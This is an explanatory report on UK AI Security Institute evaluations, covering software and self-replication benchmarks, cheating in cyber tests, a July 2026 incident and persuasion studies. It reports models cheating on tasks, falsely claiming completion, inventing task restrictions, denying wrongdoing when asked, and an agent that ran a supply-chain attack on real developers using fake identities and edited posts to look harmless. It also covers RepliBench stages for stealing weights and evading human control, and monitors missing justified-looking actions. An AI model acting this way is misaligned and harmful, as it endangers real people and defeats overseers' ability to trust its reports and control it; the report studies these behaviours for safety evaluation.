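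On the short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors. On the long ones, they started with good plans but did not test their work enough, or did not correct their early mistakes. They sometimes invented restrictions on the task or wrongly reported that they had finished part of it. In most of these cases the models failed to check their work, which does more damage in a long task because later work builds on the mistake.

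By mid-2025 the best models were much better at software tasks. For its Trends Report, AISI grouped its software tasks by how long an expert would need: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on less than 5% of their attempts at tasks in the longest group. AISI put the average success rate on these tasks in mid-2025 at 42%.

This figure is hard to compare with the May 2024 results, because the earlier tests had one group of tasks under an hour and another over four hours, while the Trends Report put everything over an hour together. A model could reach 42% by doing well on 90-minute tasks and failing nearly all the ten-hour ones.

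The tasks were also "well-scoped", meaning that the goal was clear from the start, whereas much real software work begins with a vague request. AISI also noted that delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems could make it less useful in practice. But AISI thought it might be underestimating what the models could do, because it often could not train them further and did not always build special tools for them or give them as much computing power as they could use.

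### AI research tasks

AISI tests models separately on AI research because *AI research automation* could create a feedback loop, in which better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better systems. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, progress could then outpace the testing of new models and the development of safety measures, though it might also slow down.

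AISI has published very little about how models do on these tasks. One chart in the Trends Report shows scores for three groups of autonomy tasks: basic skills that dangerous abilities depend on, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. The report links the research tasks to the risk of "AI dramatically increasing the rate of AI development" but does not describe them further or discuss their scores in the text. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a successful model adjusted an existing training program or discovered a new method. Only discovering a new method would suggest that AI could replace researchers as well as programmers.

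Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested for that harder skill in 2026. AISI had paid it in 2024 to interview AI researchers about automating their field and how to measure it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which models tried to match the improvement from a recent method for training an AI system to learn from its own mistakes, without having seen the research paper on it. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement.

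This early result compares the models with only one human method, and they might find other discoveries easier to make. It is still much less impressive than OpenAI's own figure, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that its agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help. The two results are compatible because someone else has already chosen the goal of a task that takes a few hours.

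### How much the scaffold matters

A model's score on any of these tasks depends partly on its scaffold. In 2024, AISI tested its scaffold on GAIA, a public set of problems for AI assistants. The scaffold scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best scaffold at the time and 24% for the next best. A better scaffold might have raised the 2024 results somewhat, but a gap of this size probably does not explain the complete failure on the long tasks.

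For the Trends Report, AISI measured the effect of scaffolding on SWE-bench, a public test in which models fix real faults in open-source software. It compared the best model in a simple scaffold with the best combination of model and scaffold built by outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase" in the average success rate. AISI did not specify whether this increase was relative or in percentage points. If the success rate with the simple scaffold had been 50%, a relative increase would have raised it to almost 70%, and an increase in percentage points to almost 90%.

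Until then, a new model in a simple scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. So a developer could gain more by improving the tools around an old model than by switching to a new one with basic tools. The gap had narrowed by late 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models, or SWE-bench had become too easy to show a difference.

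AISI did not publish a similar comparison for its AI research tasks. The SWE-bench result suggests scores on those tasks could also rise without a new model, but does not show by how much.

### What RepliBench tests

*Self-replication* means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers. AISI thinks the consequences could range from a nuisance, like a persistent spam program, to expensive cyber-attacks, and might be especially hard to reverse.

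AISI worked out which abilities this would require by using a version of *fault tree analysis*, an engineering method that starts with an outcome and works backwards through the conditions for it. It identified four abilities and wrote 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks, to test them. The table gives the highest score any model achieved on each ability in the third quarter of 2025, according to AISI's Trends Report.

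| Ability | What it involves | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of a protected system | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | Getting the money or rented machines to run more copies | 84% |
| Replicating | Setting up a working copy on another machine | 46% |
| Persisting | Keeping access to the new machines and avoiding a return to human control | 70% |

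The models worked in a closed environment, and AISI used simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies where it could.

When it introduced RepliBench, AISI had tested seven frontier models, and none could do everything that self-replication would require. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them when given the hardest versions of the tasks. That threshold is quite low, since a model that succeeded on only 7% of independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten.

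The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine through a cloud provider's website. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a bank-style identity check and struggled to get past realistic protections around a model's weights. AISI expected the identity check to become easier because image generators had improved since the test.

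Some failures had little to do with ability. A few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or claimed to have finished when they had done nothing. The scores therefore reflect both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and they may understate the ability of a model that refuses.

### What rose from 5% to 60%

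The most widely quoted RepliBench result, from the Trends Report, is that the best model from early 2023 had an average success rate of less than 5%, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These averages cover 11 of the 20 evaluations, and a different selection could have produced a different rise. For some older models, AISI tested a later version than the one first released, so the earliest scores may be too high and the real improvement larger.

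The 60% is an average over separate tasks, not the share of attempts in which a model replicated itself. RepliBench does not test the whole process. When it introduced the tests, AISI explained that a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate itself, but that a model that can do every part may still fail at the whole process.

### Why good parts can make a weak chain

The four record scores in the table average 70%. Different models may have set them. If one model had all four scores, and success at one stage did not affect its chances at the next, its probability of completing all four stages on the first try would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%.

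A realistic attempt probably involves more than four steps, since each of the four stages contains many. The next table shows how quickly the chance of finishing falls as steps are added, assuming every step has the same success rate and the model gets one try at each.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing 4 steps | Chance of completing 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
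| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |

An average can also hide a step that a model always fails. A model that scored 100% on 19 evaluations and zero on the twentieth would average 95%, but it could not replicate if the twentieth was essential. In April 2025, the identity check might have been such a step, unless the model found a person to help it or a way to pay that required no check.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring as models improve. If the success rate at each step rises from 60% to 95%, the chance of completing ten steps rises about a hundredfold. Allowing three independent tries at each stage would also raise the 22% in the first example to about 81%. In practice, though, a failed attempt to take a model's weights might alert their owner, who could prevent a second.

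AISI gave similar reasons in December 2025 for thinking that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. They would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tests used simplified versions of those actions. The leading models also did best at the early stages and struggled with the later ones. AISI had not published a test of the whole process, so it based its judgement on tests of the separate parts. In April it had said that testing the whole process was a task for future research and would be difficult because real systems are so complex.

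### No spontaneous attempts by December 2025

In the Trends Report, AISI defined self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. RepliBench cannot show whether a model would do this, because AISI gives the model its task. On whether models tend to do this, AISI reported only that there was no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, made the broader claim that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That was no longer true by July 2026, when, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was not self-replication, but it shows that a new generation of models may behave harmfully in tests even if the previous one did not.

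Scores on any of these tests would also be too low if a model deliberately did worse than it could.

### No published update in 2026

AISI published no new scores for its software tasks, AI research tasks or RepliBench between January and late October 2026, judging by its list of posts. It may still run these tests privately.

In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in. In October it tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. AISI also studied token limits across seven sets of tasks. Higher limits raised success rates by up to 25%, with particularly clear gains in software development and cyber security, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The older software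 results may therefore be too low even for the models that AISI tested.

The main measurements of unsupervised work that AISI published in 2026 were about hacking, and its cyber time horizons cannot be converted into a score for software development or self-replication. But the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, which shows that newer models can complete a long attack without help, at least on a network with no active defenders. The 42% and 60% figures describe models from more than a year earlier and are probably out of date.

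## How models behaved while being tested

Most of AISI's tests measure what a model can do when asked, but in 2026 AISI also published findings about what models did without being asked. On 21 July it reported widespread cheating in its cyber tests, and a week later it discovered that agents in one of those tests had been targeting real people.

### Cheating on cyber tasks

A capture-the-flag task requires a model to hack within limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer other than the target. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, and AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

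AISI counted the cases by having another language model read the full record of each run and flag any cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. The monitor still misses some cases, so the published rates are lower bounds. For example, if it flagged four in five runs with cheating, a measured rate of 12% would mean a true rate of 15%.

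All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thought the details of training mattered more. Five models from two developers are too few to rule out a modest link.

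These figures count attempts, including failed ones, so they do not show how many of AISI's scores were wrong. A successful cheat can inflate a score because the checking program only tests whether the flag is correct. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 10 and fails the other 40. Its score is 60% if the cheats count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. If AISI leaves out the 10 tasks where the model cheated, the score is 56%, but it covers only the other 90 tasks.

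AISI says its staff review the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. Reviewers can remove only the cheating they notice, and the review delays results. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Constantin wrote that most would not admit to doing anything wrong, which makes them sound more evasive than AISI's evidence shows. Models often described the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thought they might have misunderstood the rules. Either way, asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out.

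The models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write down as they work, was not a reliable guide to cheating either. It often did not mention the cheating, and in other cases a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI set up one test task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI tightened its security afterwards, but the more serious incident began four days after AISI published its account of this one.

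### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day that a second testing organisation reported similar behaviour, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

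AISI had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. It gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate per run | 95% interval |
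|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1–15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4–15% |

The intervals are exact only if the runs are independent, and these runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the later runs might have gone as planned without these messages. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

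That agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with software that the real target might use. It looked up the project's maintainers, proposed the malicious change, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

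The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

It is unclear how well the agent understood that these were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still thought the developers were part of the test.

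AISI accepted part of the blame. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to stay on the test network or to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with modern safety training did not need these instructions. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. The faulty instructions only partly explain the agents' behaviour, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

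The agents used internet access that AISI had given them. They did not break out of their *sandbox*, the isolated environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. About nine weeks later, on 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which AISI called a first phase. AISI's Zero Energy tests, reported in December, ran without an internet connection.

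### Why Mythos 5 kept going

On 23 October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped the supply-chain attack if it had known more about its target.

The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. In a long run, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a program simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing the model did reached the real world. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer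 and the scope of the test.

In replays with about four of the 16 added pieces of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 pieces. Nobody had given the model this information in July.

Mythos 5 attacked much less often, in only 3 of 25 replays, when the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK". Järviniemi and colleagues found those three attacks concerning, though they noted that such an order would normally come in the instructions and not in a summary. The press paid less attention to the 22 replays in which the model did not attack. The Indian Express wrote that evidence "did not change anything", which is true of the facts about the maintainer, but the prohibition did reduce the number of attacks.

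Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model reasoned towards the conclusion that let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. If the file is equally likely in either case, finding it should not change the odds that the maintainer is human.

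Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This suggests the errors weren't just carelessness, since careless mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the additions made "real" the correct answer in the replays, and a bad argument for a correct answer is harder to spot.

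Another possible reason the model's actions differed from what it said is that its safety training works better when it answers a direct question than when it is well into a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

A model may also have attacked without considering the harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that never considers harm has no objection to explain away, so this looks more like a lack of caution than motivated reasoning, though both could have happened in different runs.

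Another possibility is that the models recognised that the replays were simulations. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised them too often for its results to mean much. The replays also began after the agent had chosen its target and prepared the attack, and continuing a plan may be easier than starting one. The written reasoning is not enough to settle which explanation is correct, because it may not show what drove the model's actions.

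Mythos 5 was the clearest case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. That may not be entirely good news, because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its conduct, and models that write this generally do not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

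### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic exchanged findings with AISI but published its own analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% figure applies to replays from a point in one of the worst runs, not to hacking tasks in general. In the July test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in about a fifth of its runs.

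The company called the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and noted that the safeguards it uses on its generally released models had been off during the test. But it also said the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these", The Indian Express reported.

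Anthropic's claim about its internal systems is hard to check from outside, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In a separate investigation of incidents in its own cyber tests, Anthropic identified "biased reasoning" as a recurring problem. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in that earlier case, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic may still be right about July, since the two incidents were different and the company has more than one monitor. AISI has passed the July transcripts to METR for an independent review.

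### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI also built tests in which models could attempt an attack like the one in July without being able to reach anyone outside the test. On 28 September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the tests.

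The newer model therefore did this more than four times as often. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right, because a model can improve on average across many kinds of test while getting worse on one. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that the older model would have started but not finished.

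Varied simulations are a better check on model behaviour than a single July transcript, which could be unusual. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight recent models cybersecurity challenges in 100 different scenarios and recorded whether the models attacked anyone unconnected with the challenge. They found that models besides Mythos 5 made the same kind of attack.

One weakness of simulations is that models can often recognise them. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite precautions. The simulated attack rate could be too high if a model attacks because it knows its targets are imaginary and expects no harm, or too low if it behaves better than usual because it suspects someone is testing its conduct. Nobody knows the size of either effect for Astra.

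AISI recommends taking bad behaviour in simulations seriously even when a model says that nothing is real. In July, Mythos 5 made a similar claim about people who did exist. Some models also say during ordinary use that they are in a simulation, so a model that believes this could still hurt someone.

### What this means for ordinary use

These percentages don't measure how likely someone using a chatbot or coding assistant is to see such behaviour. AISI had told the models to hack, often set them very hard problems and switched off filters that the public versions have. It did not test Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers can buy. In August it said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

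Some of the conditions are fairly common, however. Companies give agents internet access and leave them to work for hours, and people often set tasks that turn out to be impossible as written. If the main cause in July was persistence on a difficult task, the same behaviour could appear in ordinary office work, though probably with less dangerous results when the task does not involve hacking. If the cause was specific to hacking exercises, where a model may have learned to treat everything it encounters as part of the exercise, most users have little to worry about. AISI's studies cover only cyber tasks, so they are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

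AISI was more concerned about agents inside AI companies and other organisations with privileged access, where filters may be off and the models are often newer than any the public can use. In December 2026 it reported that newer systems are also harder to monitor.

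## Persuasion: large experiments on changing people's minds

AISI and several universities ran two studies with tens of thousands of paid participants to find out how well models can change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, led both.

### The *Science* study

The first study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, using 707 political positions. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, according to their July 2025 preprint.

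Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. Participants could collect their basic fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end, in percentage points. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

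An effect of 9 points is a change in the average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The average would rise by 9 points if everyone moved by 9, or if 18% of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Many of those who moved would still be on the same side of the question as before.

Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.94 points more. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or between 3 and 4 points if the effect was 9 points at first.

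### Size, training, instructions and personalisation

The study's main purpose was to find out what makes a model more persuasive. In the table, the baseline is the persuasive effect without the change, and the relative gain is the added points divided by the baseline.

| Change | Baseline (points) | Added effect (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
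| 100 times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 3.19 | 30% |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.62 | 3.50 | 41% |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Persuasion training, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

The relative gains sound large because the baselines are small. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, compared with 10.60 for models told to use facts and evidence. The second effect is 27% larger, but if average agreement started at 50, it would end at about 61 instead of 58. Few people would notice such a difference in themselves, though it could matter across a large population.

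*Model size* had a clear effect only among the open-weight models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained with their own undisclosed methods, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. AISI wrote in its Trends Report that persuasiveness increased with size "in both cases", a stronger claim than the paper's result for the companies' models supports.

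A model's training could make more difference to its persuasiveness than its size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell from this comparison which kind of training was responsible.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a *reward model*, which predicts how far a reply will move the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one. A simpler method, training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, produced no significant gain.

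The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. This increase is probably the source of the "51%" in the paper's summary. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that training could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive commercial ones.

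This is true of the older GPT-4o, which scored 8.62, but the newer version scored 11.76. The small model also relied on a version of GPT-4o, which served as the reward model that chose its replies. Copying the method would require a reward model and thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which is still far cheaper than training a leading model from scratch.

The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories and to appeal to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may suit human persuaders better than AI.

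*Personalisation* mattered least, even though it has caused much of the public worry about political persuasion since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point.

The most persuasive combination of all these factors had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. These people had more room to move up the scale, which may explain part of the difference.

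### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their messages. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The researchers assigned the instructions and models at random but not the number of claims, so this is good evidence of a link but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people.

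The conversations contained 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% were accurate.

Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. The program and the people therefore mostly agreed on which claims were more accurate, but this does not establish that a score of 50 is the right cutoff. The 81% depends on that cutoff, so it is less reliable than the comparisons between models.

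The newer GPT-4o is the clearest example of the problem. When instructed to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under other instructions. The average conversation therefore contained at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two.

In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Persuasion training with the reward model also reduced accuracy, but only by 2.2 percentage points. Among the open-weight models with the same training, however, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate.

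The models do not seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but it became no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of accurate ones, rather than because it lies to persuade, though listeners hear the same errors either way.

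### Debaters and canvassers

Six months after the *Science* study compared models with each other, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. The preprint reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 typed conversations.

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Software randomly assigned each participant to chat with a human or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

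| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

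No individual came close to AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9. The statistical method pulls each person's result towards the average for their group, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader, but an analysis without this adjustment found no convincing exception either.

Speed explains most of AI's lead. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters (the interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6 points). It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

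So the models were about as persuasive per message as the debaters, and won by writing more. Some test conditions made this easier. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with ready-made answers would be faster than the debaters. But a campaign's chatbot would have the same speed advantage as the models in the experiment, so the result is relevant wherever people argue by text.

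The study provides less evidence about speech. The researchers narrowed the title of the November 2026 revision to limit the claim to "text-based dialogue". They also note that all the persuaders were strangers, and that people may listen more to someone they know and trust.

The result was closer in an earlier comparison, *This House Debates AI*, in which Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters chose the winners, so the win rate doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The model was also older than most of those in the 2026 experiments.

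Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Outsiders cannot study the arguments in full because AISI shares only 24 example conversations. The rest often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

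### Three times the donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The June version of the preprint described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the figures in the revised version give a ratio of 3.2.

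The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If it was 11.6 pence and the AI's effect was still 21, the AI was less than twice as effective. The difference between the two effects is better established, at 14.7 pence with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same top prize as the debaters. But they had to type their appeals, and most of their professional experience was probably in talking to people. The participants were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account. The experiment shows that AI can affect people's actions as well as their stated opinions, but only when the stakes are low.

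The effects had mostly disappeared by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 to share, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount given.

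### From a paid survey to an election

Both studies measured the effects of conversations on people who had agreed to take part and were paying attention. In an election, a campaign would have to find such people first. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important constraint, because long conversations full of information persuade best and are probably also the hardest to get people to have outside a survey.

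Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves opinion by 10 points per conversation, reaches 5% of voters a month before polling day, and 40% of the effect lasts until the vote. The average shift across all voters would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points. If the chatbot reached half the voters, the shift would be 2 points. If it still reached only 5% but was 27% more persuasive, the shift would be about 0.25 points.

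Ben Tappin, who worked on both studies, similarly argued in a 2025 preprint that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in mass digital persuasion. Nyhan and colleagues are also sceptical in a 2026 paper, *Easy to produce, hard to persuade*. Limited attention and existing opinions have long made it hard to change many people's minds permanently, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

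In an AISI survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But asking a chatbot what the parties propose is different from agreeing to a nine-minute argument with a model that is trying to change the user's mind.

AISI also compared chatbots with internet search as sources of political information. Chatbots increased belief in accurate statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as search did. AISI concluded that models' growing persuasive power had not yet increased belief in misinformation in the real world, though it noted that other studies had reached different results.

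Competing messages would probably weaken the effect further. Participants heard only one side of an issue, from one persuader, before the researchers measured their opinion, while voters in a campaign also hear from opponents, journalists and friends. If both sides used equally good chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues worry more about unequal access, and about AI companies that could decide which positions their models will argue for.

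The choice of topics is another reason for caution. When the researchers compiled most of the issues for the *Science* study, they removed topics that referred directly to individual people, so the results concern policies and provide little evidence about candidates. Many voters have weaker opinions on a housing policy than on a party leader they have watched for years, and someone who changes their mind about the policy may still vote for the same party.

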